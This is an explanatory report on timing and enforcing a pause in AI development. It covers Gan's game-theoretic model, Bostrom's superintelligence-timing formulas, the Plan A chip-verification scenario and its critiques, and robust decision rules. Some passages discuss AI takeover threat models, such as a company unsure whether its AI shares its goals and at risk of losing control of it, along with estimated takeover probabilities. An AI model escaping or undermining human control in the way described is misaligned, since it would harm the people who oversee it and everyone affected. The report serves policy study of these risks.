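Gan repeats the analysis with 36 months of full-speed development instead of 18. The agreement's last month barely changes, from 18.9 to 19.1, but pausing reduces the risk less. A 36-month joint pause leaves a 10.3% chance of catastrophe instead of 2.3%, mostly because the follower's safety research is slower. If the follower's safety research is as fast as the leader's, the chance is 1.5%. A leader that pauses alone now does best to start in month 14.8, which leaves a 49% risk instead of 29%.

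Changing the danger has a larger effect. The governments in the main example believe that a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, although the chance in the simulation is 80%. If they believed it was 80%, the leader would not respond to cheating. Restarting development would give it a 20% chance of surviving with a share of control worth 2, an expected gain of 0.4, but the extra development alone would reduce its payoff by 0.6. The follower could then cheat without a response, however good the monitoring was. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the agreement is supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

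Gan also reruns the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%. The chance of catastrophe in a race is then 28%, and the leader would be willing to restart development from the first day. But the countries gain less from pausing, so the agreement can be sustained only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. In these runs, the agreement works best when governments are worried enough to pay for monitoring but still willing to race if the other side cheats.

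How much governments value survival can have the same double effect. In the main example, each government values survival at 1 and full control of the future at an additional 4. If each valued survival at 2, the response time needed would fall from 6.9 months to 4.3, and the agreement could last longer. If each valued survival at more than 3, it would rather keep waiting than restart a dangerous race, so its threat to restart the race would no longer deter anyone.

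### What each country knows about the other

Inspectors may also reveal which country is ahead, which could change how carefully each country works. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied this problem in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). According to Gan, their model solves for the level of safety countries choose when they have different information about national capabilities. They mainly ask how risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive the race is.

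A simple example, invented for this report, shows why both matter. A country is equally likely to be slightly ahead of a careful rival or slightly behind it. If the country is careful too, it wins only if it was ahead, and the chance of catastrophe is 5%. If it cuts corners, it always wins, but the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0.

| Value of losing the race | Risk if the country doesn't know its position | Average risk if it knows |
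| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 5% | 17.5% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 17.5% |

A country that knows its position in the race is careful when ahead and cuts corners when behind. If losing is tolerable, a country that doesn't know its position is always careful, so keeping it uncertain is safer. If losing is nearly as bad as a catastrophe, an uncertain country always cuts corners, and telling it its position makes the race safer. Negotiators who expect losing to be tolerable might therefore prefer inspectors who report only whether each side is complying. The rival's behaviour is fixed in this example, so a serious analysis would also have to work out the rival's choices.

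### Counting only the people alive today

Gan's risk figures exclude any benefits that powerful AI might bring. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts the benefits, but only for people who already exist. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die without a medical breakthrough.

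In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below 97%. Much of this depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

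Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best waiting time in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is today's risk, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, m₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year, and m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these waiting times:

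| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 20% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

With a starting risk of 50%, a nine-year delay does harm if safety research cuts the risk by 1% a year, but is the best choice if it cuts the risk by 5% a year. If safety research is very fast, the best delay becomes short again because the work is soon done.

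The risk remaining at launch can be large. In the nine-year case, people launch superintelligence when it still has a 32% chance of killing everyone. Waiting another year would lower that risk by about 1.6 percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die of other causes in that time, which cancels the gain.

With Gan's starting risk of 75% and a 64% fall each year, the formula gives a wait of 3.4 years, or about 40 months. This is roughly twice as long as the agreement is supportable in Gan's main example. The comparison is rough because the two models define the danger differently, but it suggests that a pause could be worthwhile and still be hard for rivals to maintain.

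Bostrom also varies how people value their own future. In the nine-year case, discounting future years by 3% a year raises the wait to 15 years, because a very long life then counts for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait falls to about six years. Old, sick or poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the wait further. An effective anti-ageing treatment that didn't need superintelligence would lengthen it.

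### When to pause, and who should do it

In a more detailed model, Bostrom supposes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He assumes that progress slows again once they have solved the easier problems. The best policy is then often "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment.

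He also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best launch date then depends on the results. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. These tests can expose a very dangerous system but are poor at distinguishing between moderately dangerous ones. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass does little to help developers tell which one they have.

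Bostrom assumes in his formulas that one decision-maker can set the launch date, and he lists many ways a real pause could backfire. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again. It could move the work into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent, or governments might keep the powers they acquired to enforce it.

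He finds a pause by a single leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement powers and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that current leads last only a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two sides might agree to temporarily suspend large training runs, perhaps with inspectors.

Gan's results suggest that such an agreement would be especially hard to support. When two countries are equal, one that cheats takes the lead immediately, so the agreement can work only if a small lead doesn't give a decisive advantage. At the example's monitoring cost, the lead needed for a decisive advantage must be at least about seven months. If it is 12 months, the agreement is supportable until month 12.4.

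### The objection to Bostrom's values

Critics on LessWrong objected that Bostrom's choice of values largely determines his answer. If only the lifespans of existing people count, and superintelligence is the only likely way to extend them greatly, then accepting a high chance of extinction follows almost automatically. They said he should have made this much clearer, since readers could take the surgery comparison as general advice. Many existing people also want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue after they themselves die.

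Bostrom replied that he would not necessarily endorse this view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it is useful to study the parts separately, as he did in earlier papers that gave great weight to future generations. He added that governments already behave more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. He also argued that concern for children favours a longer wait, while concern for elderly parents favours a shorter one.

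This is a reasonable defence of working out what a narrow view implies, but it doesn't help someone who holds several views and has to decide how long to wait. Even a little concern for the future changes the answer a great deal. One reader proposed a test in which people give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. The last row below goes further and assumes a planner who cares only whether humanity survives and who expects other dangers to carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. All three rows use a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year.

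| What counts | Waiting time | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the life expectancy of existing people | 9 years | 32% |
| The same, but they give up 10% of it for later generations | 22 years | 16% |
| Only humanity's survival | 64 years | 2% |

Bostrom's finding that the best delays are usually modest is therefore sensitive to his values. His advice to save a short pause for the final stage depends less on them, because anyone who can pause only briefly should do so when safety research achieves the most. But it does depend on his guess that safety research will speed up once researchers can study the finished system.

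## Testing an intervention with written scenarios and exercises

In Gan's main example, a joint pause stops being supportable after about 19 months because monitoring costs too much. A real pause could also end because a new president dislikes it, or because guards keep inspectors waiting at the gate while someone moves the chips. People can look for such events without equations by writing out in detail what would happen or by acting it out together.

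### Asking what happens next

The AI Futures Project calls the written version "scenario scrutiny" in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The writer supposes that somebody adopts a proposal, then keeps asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is still acting in their own interests. She notes where the story breaks down, or can continue only with an assumption that isn't stated in the proposal.

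The plan to sequence genetic material in sewage is easy to test this way. In the story, a laboratory finds an unfamiliar sequence while the hospitals are still quiet. Its director wants a second sample before she risks a false alarm. The health ministry has no rule about what counts as an alarm, and the minister doesn't want to close schools when nobody seems to be ill. If officials take eight days longer to act on this signal than they would to act on full hospital wards, the twelve-day lead in the earlier example shrinks to four. They then catch the outbreak at half, rather than an eighth, of the size it would have reached without the alarm. The fix is to agree beforehand who must act on which signal, which nobody would have discovered by improving the sequencing.

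The AI Futures Project thinks many proposals for governing advanced AI fail such a test. One of its examples is strict liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. Suppose a company has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can't tell whether the AI shares its goals. It may lose control of the AI if it carries on, and will lose its lead if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects this choice, because courts may no longer function by the time anyone could sue.

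Supporters of liability can reply that they have other dangers in mind, such as criminals misusing AI. The project accepts that answer, but asks them to write a story in which the law makes a difference and then consider how far it departs from what they expect to happen.

A convincing story of success is only a minimum requirement. The project compares it to a builder's blueprint, which a client should insist on seeing but which isn't enough reason to hire the builder. Detail also makes a story feel more probable than it is. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked a second group about a break that followed a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, although its scenario was a special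 case of the first group's. If a plan needs ten things to go right, and each has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all ten go right is only about 35%.

### An agreement built on counting chips

The AI Futures Project has tested its own main proposal this way at great length. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. On its blog, the project calls this the "least bad plan" it knows of, and it stresses that it is recommending the plan, not predicting it.

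*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) goes through the story year by year. In 2029 the United States proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare what they have, each country sends inspectors to the other, and everyone stops training new models, though people can keep using existing ones. Research restarts in 2030 under joint rules, then pauses again in 2035 once AI matches the best human experts in every field. Researchers then spend five years learning to make AI trustworthy before anyone moves towards superintelligence.

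In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), one of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives four principles for the deal. Governments should buy time, make AI research almost completely public, let other companies and countries catch up, and be able to reverse the build-up of chips if the deal collapses.

Neither government has to trust the other, because the chips are hard to hide. Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres, and inspectors could use sales records to trace many of the rest. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips.

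The remainder is still a lot of hardware. According to Hamamoto, owners eventually have to account for any holding above 0.001% of the world's compute, which is about 2,800 H100s (a common Nvidia chip) or their equivalent. The world's total is therefore roughly 280 million, and a country that hid 1% would have the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. Alexander says the team expects such a secret project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

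The plan therefore depends on the assumption that huge numbers of chips are needed. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader argued that researchers may discover an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware is enough, and that a policy of open research would give it to everybody. The plan does try to slow down work on algorithms, but the reader preferred to restrict what researchers may publish and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm, and either could run it in secret.

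Writing the story changed the plan in at least one important way. The authors had the two countries agree to pause, then realised that much of the technology for checking such a pause didn't exist yet. So they added a crash programme to develop it a few years earlier in the story. The AI Futures Project says this also changed its current priorities. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, supports that choice, finding that research now could make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a security concern, though he expects detailed rules for AI in weapons to stay politically very difficult.

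### What the authors think of their own chances

| Event | Estimate | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments adopt Plan A or something like it | 5–20% | Authors, in Rodriguez and Cox |
| Governments adopt Plan A | 3–15% | Five authors, in Hamamoto |
| Total catastrophe even with Plan A | About 15% | Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez and Cox |
| AI takes over even though the US attempts Plan A from 2029 | 28% | Eli Lifland, in Hamamoto |
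| AI takes over after a race at nearly full speed | 75% | Eli Lifland, in Hamamoto |

The authors give different figures for catastrophe partly because they disagree, but they may also be answering different questions. Lifland's 28% is a median across various ways of carrying out the plan, including bad ones.

Lifland estimates that attempting Plan A instead of racing lowers the chance of a takeover by 47 percentage points. But the alternative to Plan A might be a policy in which the United States only regulates its own companies and uses measures such as export controls. He puts the chance of a takeover under that policy at 55%, and attempting Plan A instead lowers it by 27 points.

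The story also has to last until 2040. In the comments on a post by Zvi, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who seems to belong to the team put the chance that a secret project reaches expert-level AI undetected before then at around 10%, and the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades at more like 50%. Spread evenly over eleven years, the second risk is about 6% a year, and a deal with the same yearly risk would have only a 28% chance of lasting twenty years. The authors don't recommend an indefinite halt, which some of their critics prefer, mainly because they expect it to collapse before researchers have made enough progress on safety.

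All these probabilities are judgements by people who had just spent a year on the plan. In August 2026 the team estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as its earlier story, *AI 2027*, had predicted. That record is a reason to take the team's technical forecasts seriously, but it provides very little evidence about whether China would accept an American offer in 2029.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, is the most detailed outside criticism. It argues that if the deal breaks down, the plan could make the danger it is meant to prevent much worse. During the slowdown, governments hold back better algorithms but let companies keep building data centres. The world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence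 explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, about five times as fast.

| When the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | How long an explosion takes if it would have taken a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | The same | One year |
| 2033 | 100 times | Two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | Less than a day |

The authors knew about this problem and proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", in which America builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China's forces, and China builds its own in Canada. If either country cheats, the other can destroy its chips.

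Davidson doubts that inspectors would notice cheating in time, since a few days could be too long. But he worries most about whether a government would actually destroy the cheat's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works when each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Here, the same fear would stop China from destroying America's data centres if America cheated, because China would lose its own too. China would also fall further behind. Under the plan it has more than half as much compute as America, but both countries would be left with only their reserves, which match what each had before the deal, and America's reserve is ten times as large. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy.

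He suggests letting very reliable AI systems carry out the attack without waiting for human approval. That solves the problem of a hesitant president, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the economy in both countries.

Davidson leans towards a different plan, in which governments stop the growth of compute and let algorithms improve slowly. If that turns out badly, they can add data centres later, whereas few governments would agree to demolish trillions of dollars' worth of them. The drawback is that algorithms, unlike data centres, leak to secret projects. *Additional research for Plan A*, by a member of the team, makes the same point and lists Davidson's version among the alternatives that someone should write out in full.

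Plan A has had much more public scrutiny than any rival plan. This makes the plans hard to compare fairly, because a plan that nobody has written out will seem to have fewer problems.

### A country that makes only good decisions

Alexander acknowledges that America makes only wise choices in the story, while every other country acts in its own interests. The story can therefore show what a good policy might achieve, but it doesn't test whether an American government would adopt that policy or stick to it. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan as the team wrote it, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Zvi reports that many people had the same trouble. The team has since pointed readers to a supplement that separates the two.

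METR evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. One of its employees, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, recently questioned AI companies about their risks. She had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact what they had told her. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. If all the companies' research were public, outsiders could look for problems they hadn't thought to ask about. But this would require the government to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and America would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a weaker system of outside auditors instead.

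China may not behave as the story requires either. One critic in Zvi's collection thinks China would accept equality in AI but never a deal that confirmed American superiority, and another adds that America would insist on staying ahead. If both are right, no deal would satisfy both countries. The authors argue that cheating isn't worthwhile because a secret project has less than a 10% chance of winning, but a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that China might sign and cheat anyway, simply because the agreement slows America down.

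Other objections matter less. In the story, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, which many readers found absurd. Zvi agrees with one commentator that slower growth wouldn't change the recommendations much, and this seems right for the inspections and the pause. It may be less true of the plan's politics, since payments from the new wealth help keep voters happy after they lose their jobs.

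By late July, Kokotajlo was recommending a different order from the one in the story. He now thinks America should first regulate its own companies, which would also slow the Chinese developers who learn from them, and then invite China to match those regulations.

### Testing a policy against several futures

A single story covers one path, and its author may become too attached to it. Policy stress-testing uses several contrasting scenarios instead, usually written by someone else. The Futures Toolkit, a manual for civil servants from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes how to do this in a workshop. Small groups each take one scenario and judge how well each of the policy's objectives would hold up in it. The groups then compare their findings, keep the objectives that hold up in every scenario, and change or drop the others.

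GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) provides five futures for testing an intervention. The last column of the table below gives invented results for a rule requiring companies to get a licence before training any AI with more than a certain amount of compute.

| Scenario | What it involves | How the licensing rule does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Very capable models that anyone can download | Works only before release, since nobody can recall a model afterwards |
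| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Capable but narrow systems replace workers | Misses most of the harm |
| AI "Wild West" | Many developers, and widespread misuse | Misses smaller and foreign developers |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | One system may be too general for anyone to evaluate fully | Covers the right company, but officials can't tell whether to grant the licence |
| AI Disappoints | Slow progress | Adds paperwork for little benefit |

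The officials might conclude that they need people who can evaluate advanced systems before they need a licensing law. They might also add a duty to report serious accidents, which would be somewhat useful in all five futures.

The result depends heavily on which scenarios officials use. All five of these end in 2030, so a policy could pass in every one and still fail in 2035. Officials can reduce the risk of missing what one team missed by adding other teams' work, such as CFG's *The future of AI*, whose scenarios range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

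### Letting other people play the rivals

The writer of a scenario has to invent everyone's reactions, and the rivals she invents tend to be as reasonable as she is. A reader of *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* objected that real leaders sometimes act from ego, and that a public insult could change a country's AI policy even if its interests stayed the same. In a role-play exercise, other people make the rivals' decisions. The AI Futures Project runs one and finds it useful because each player pursues the goals of an assigned role.

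Intelligence Rising is probably the best-documented exercise about AI. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. Over several turns, they decide what to research, which policies to adopt and what to keep secret, while facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues, draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It reports that races between the teams were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust, and that cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

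These are useful warnings for anyone designing something like Plan A. But the designers decided how quickly AI advances and how easily one team can steal from another, so a pattern that appears in many games may come from the rules. The players also know that the consequences aren't real, and the lessons rely largely on what facilitators noticed. To test a particular policy, organisers would have to play the same game with and without it, and record what each team knew and which moves it considered and rejected. They would also need many games, because a failure that happens in one game in ten has a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five games and an 88% chance in twenty.

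Researchers have checked role play against real events in other fields. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong used nine real conflicts whose outcomes the participants didn't know. People who thought hard about how each side saw the situation, without acting it out, predicted the actual decision about a third of the time, hardly better than the 28% expected from guessing. When groups of students took the roles and negotiated, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

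That is a good reason to have other people play the rivals instead of imagining their moves, as the writer of a scenario must. It may not carry over fully to AI, because the researchers could describe real disputes to their players, while the designers of an AI exercise have to guess what the dispute will be. Nobody can score most of the Intelligence Rising games this way yet, because the decisions they portray have not been made.

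## Choosing between interventions when the tests disagree

Once analysts have tested several interventions under the same sets of assumptions, they can put the results in one table. If one intervention does best under every set, the choice is easy. Usually each does well under assumptions where another does badly, so the planner needs a rule for weighing the results.

This example compares three invented interventions against a severe pandemic. X is an international ban on risky research, Y is a set of general defences such as lamps and air filters, and Z splits the money between them. Assumption sets A to D differ on where pandemics start and how well countries comply with the ban. The table gives each intervention's percentage chance of avoiding the pandemic under each set.

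| Intervention | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 90 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Y | 60 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Z | 70 | 75 | 40 | 45 |

### Four rules

To find the expected value of an intervention, the planner multiplies each result by the probability of that assumption set and adds up. Suppose she gives A a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each:

- X: 0.7 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 74
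- Y: 0.7 × 60 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 55 + 0.1 × 50 = 58.5
- Z: 0.7 × 70 + 0.1 × 75 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 45 = 65

X wins. Because the entries are themselves probabilities, 74 is the overall percentage chance of avoiding the pandemic.

The other three rules don't require probabilities for A to D. Maximin picks the intervention with the highest worst result. The worst results are 20 for X, 50 for Y and 40 for Z, so it picks Y.

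Minimax regret picks the intervention whose largest regret is smallest. The best available results are 90 in A, 75 in B, 55 in C and 50 in D. Subtracting each intervention's result from these gives the regrets:

| Intervention | A | B | C | D | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Y | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Z | 20 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Z wins.

Satisficing means looking for a result that is good enough. The planner sets a threshold and counts the assumption sets in which each intervention reaches it. At a threshold of 50, X passes in A and B, Y passes in all four, and Z passes in A and B, so Y wins. At 65, X passes only in A, Y never passes, and Z passes in A and B, so Z wins.

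All three interventions have now won at least once, though nobody has disputed a single number in the table. The winner under satisficing depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | X | Y | Z | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Y |
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 65 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Z |
| 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 | X |

A planner who sets the threshold after seeing the results can therefore decide which intervention wins. She should set the threshold beforehand and give a reason for it.

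Expected value gives her similar freedom, because she chooses the probabilities. If B, C and D split the remaining probability equally, Y is best when A's probability is below 14%, Z when it is between 14% and 45%, and X when it is above 45%. She can publish these ranges without committing to a single probability for A.

Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and the two together, in a study that *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) uses as its main example. They mapped which policy was preferable at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that breaks the usual assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large.

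### Comparisons on water and flood plans

Engineers have compared such rules on real planning problems, many of them about water. Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, studied the water supply of the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. They varied how planners find candidate plans, choose the futures to test, measure robustness and identify the important uncertainties, and these choices led to substantially different plans. For this case, they recommend satisficing on several measures at once, with thresholds that researchers carefully elicit from the people affected. For example, a town might want a reliable supply and stable water bills, and count only the futures in which a plan provides both.

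McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, looked at how often different measures agree. They used plans for Adelaide's water supply (72 plans in 125 futures), the operation of Lake Como in Italy (19 plans in 28 futures), and flood protection on the Waas, an invented river based on part of the Rhine delta (11 plans in 3,000 futures). For every pair of plans, they checked whether two measures ranked the pair the same way. These are some of the results, where the plain average is expected value with equal weights:

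| Measures compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, flood damage | Waas, casualties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Plain average and maximin | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimax regret and maximin | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |

The rules largely agree outside Adelaide. If one plan beats another in every future, all of these rules rank the two the same way. The invented table for X, Y and Z exaggerates how much the rules disagree, because its numbers were chosen to make them disagree.

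In Adelaide, many plans had a worst future in which supply fell short of demand every year. Maximin scores a plan only on its worst future, so it ranked all these plans as equal, however well they did in the other 124 futures. It would have given a planner almost no help in choosing among them.

Two measures can agree on most pairs of plans and still disagree about which plan is best. Adelaide's 72 plans make 2,556 pairs, so two measures that agree on 95% of them still rank about 128 pairs differently, and one of those pairs could be the two best plans. The published comparison of pairs also leaves out satisficing, the measure that Herman and his co-authors recommend.

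Some measures of robustness hardly resemble the four rules. One that McPhail and colleagues tested describes how peaked the distribution of a plan's results is, and in Adelaide it agreed with the plain average on only 9% of pairs. Measures of spread can badly mislead a planner who uses them alone, because a plan that fails equally in every future has no spread.

McPhail and colleagues advise planners to match the measure to the problem. A city that must not run out of water has a natural threshold. If its officials mainly fear paying for an unneeded desalination plant, regret measured in money suits them better. This sensible advice doesn't settle the choice between X, Y and Z. Nobody can guarantee that there will be no pandemic, so the planner's threshold has to be a probability, and the problem provides no basis for deciding whether 50% or 65% is good enough.

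### The case for best-guess probabilities

The philosopher John Broome, whose view Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, accepts that the evidence on climate policy doesn't point to one exact set of probabilities. His advice is still to "do your best with probabilities and values". He would make a best guess and maximise expected value, because he thinks the theory behind this approach is well founded.

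That advice is especially hard to reject when the entries are chances of avoiding a single disaster. With money, a cautious person can reasonably prefer a certain £50 to an even chance of £110, because each extra pound is worth less to her than the one before. A percentage point of safety doesn't lose value this way. If the planner believes her probabilities and chooses Y over X, she raises the total risk of the pandemic from 26% to 41.5%. Caution about the pandemic can't justify that increase, so to choose Y she needs a reason to distrust the probabilities.

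She may well have one. Mogensen and Thorstad think the main attraction of robustness is that the option that is best under our best-guess probabilities can be catastrophic under others that the evidence doesn't rule out. X does very well in A and badly in D, and the 0.7 for A might be little more than a hunch. *What Makes A Good Decision?*, by Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), goes further and warns that trying to maximise utility under such uncertainty may be self-deceptive. Water planners usually keep investing until another pound of spending reduces the expected cost of shortages by only a pound, and *Risk, Robustness and Water Resources Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) points out that this rule may not guarantee robustness if the climate changes.

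A defender of expected value can reply that the planner should work out how wrong her guess about A would have to be to change her choice. X has the highest expected value whenever A's probability is above 56%, however she divides the rest among B, C and D. If her 70% could reasonably be anything from 60% to 80%, she can choose X without much worry. The dispute matters when the evidence is also consistent with a probability of 10% or 20%.

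### Counting the experts who find a plan acceptable

Robust satisficing is the main alternative for such cases. Schwartz and colleagues describe it as deciding what outcome is good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. These circumstances can be sets of assumptions, as in the first table, or different probabilities for those sets. Mogensen and Thorstad focus on the version with probabilities.

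Suppose three experts have probabilities that all fit the evidence:

| Expert | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 74 | 58.5 | 65 |
| 2 | 0.25 each | 50 | 56.25 | 57.5 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 35 | 54 | 48.5 |

Some of the rules philosophers have proposed for this situation are little help. A rule that permits any option ranked best by at least one expert allows all three, while one that requires every expert to rank the option best allows none. A third rule applies maximin to the expected values and picks Y, because its lowest value, 54, is higher than the lowest value of either other option. Mogensen and Thorstad object that this gives the most extreme expert too much power. Expert 2 could change his estimates a lot without affecting the choice, as long as someone else was more pessimistic about each option.

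Robust satisficing selects the option that is acceptable to the most experts. With a threshold of 50, X and Z are each acceptable to two experts and Y to all three, so the method selects Y.

The earlier objection that counting runs hides a choice of probabilities also applies to counting experts. Giving each expert one vote looks like giving each a one-third chance of being right. But averaging the experts' probabilities with those weights gives 0.35, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.25 for A to D, which could be used directly. The expected values would be 53 for X, 56.25 for Y and 57 for Z, so Z would have the highest. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that anyone with probabilities over probabilities ends up with ordinary ones. It would also be odd to give the experts exact probabilities while saying that the evidence is too poor to give any to A to D.

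Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the objection works only if exactly one expert has the correct probabilities. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, hold that even an ideal reasoner would have vague opinions when the evidence is vague. On this view, the three experts together represent the evidence, and no single expert has the correct probabilities. The count then measures how broadly the evidence supports an option.

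They aren't sure how persuasive this reply is. Researchers who use Robust Decision Making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply is also much weaker when the planner counts assumption sets instead of experts, because exactly one assumption set is true.

The count doesn't always require probabilities, though. Y reaches 50 in all of A to D, so it gives at least a 50% chance of avoiding the pandemic whatever their probabilities are. At a threshold of 65, Z passes everywhere X does and also in B, so X can't be more likely than Z to reach 65. The objection matters when each option passes somewhere the other fails, because the planner then has to decide which passes matter more.

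### Why use a fixed threshold

If we count only the experts who think an option is the best, similar options can split their support and lose to a less popular one. An older rule, Starr's domain criterion, counts in roughly this way, and Mogensen and Thorstad compare it to an election in which each voter names one candidate. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy and its supporters divide equally, each version gets 30% and the tax wins with 40%. When voters can approve of as many candidates as they like, most supporters of one version will also approve of the other, and the combined policy still wins.

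Planners can divide any policy into versions almost without limit. They could count a research ban with monthly inspections and one with quarterly inspections as one option or two, and that decision shouldn't affect the choice between X and Y.

Minimax regret has a related weakness. Adding an option that hardly anyone would choose can change which of the others it picks. If the first table also included an intervention W that gives an 80% chance in C and 10% everywhere else, the best result in C would rise from 55% to 80%. The largest regrets would become 50 for X, 30 for Y, 40 for Z and 80 for W, so the rule would pick Y instead of Z. With a fixed threshold, adding W doesn't change how X, Y and Z compare.

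Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold to the regret measures common in Robust Decision Making, partly because they think regret fits catastrophes poorly. If a runaway greenhouse effect were already certain to make the Earth uninhabitable, every policy would have the same result and therefore no regret, even though that result would be a catastrophe.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommended regret partly because leaders want choices that won't look foolish afterwards. A better argument is that regret gives more weight to the cases where the choice matters. If X, Y and Z gave chances of 5%, 4% and 3% under an assumption set where none of them works well, maximin would choose X for a one-point advantage over Y, while regret would still choose Z. But a fixed threshold of 50% has the same advantage, because all three would fail under that assumption set and the comparison between them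 wouldn't change.

The threshold is also the weakest part of robust satisficing. It treats a 49% chance of avoiding a pandemic as no better than 0%, and a 100% chance as no better than 50%. A planner can reduce this problem by using the threshold only to narrow the list, then choosing among the remaining options on other grounds. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest something similar, mainly so that nobody picks an option when a better one is available. They also concede that other voting methods need no threshold and might be better than approval voting, and they call this the strongest obstacle to their defence.

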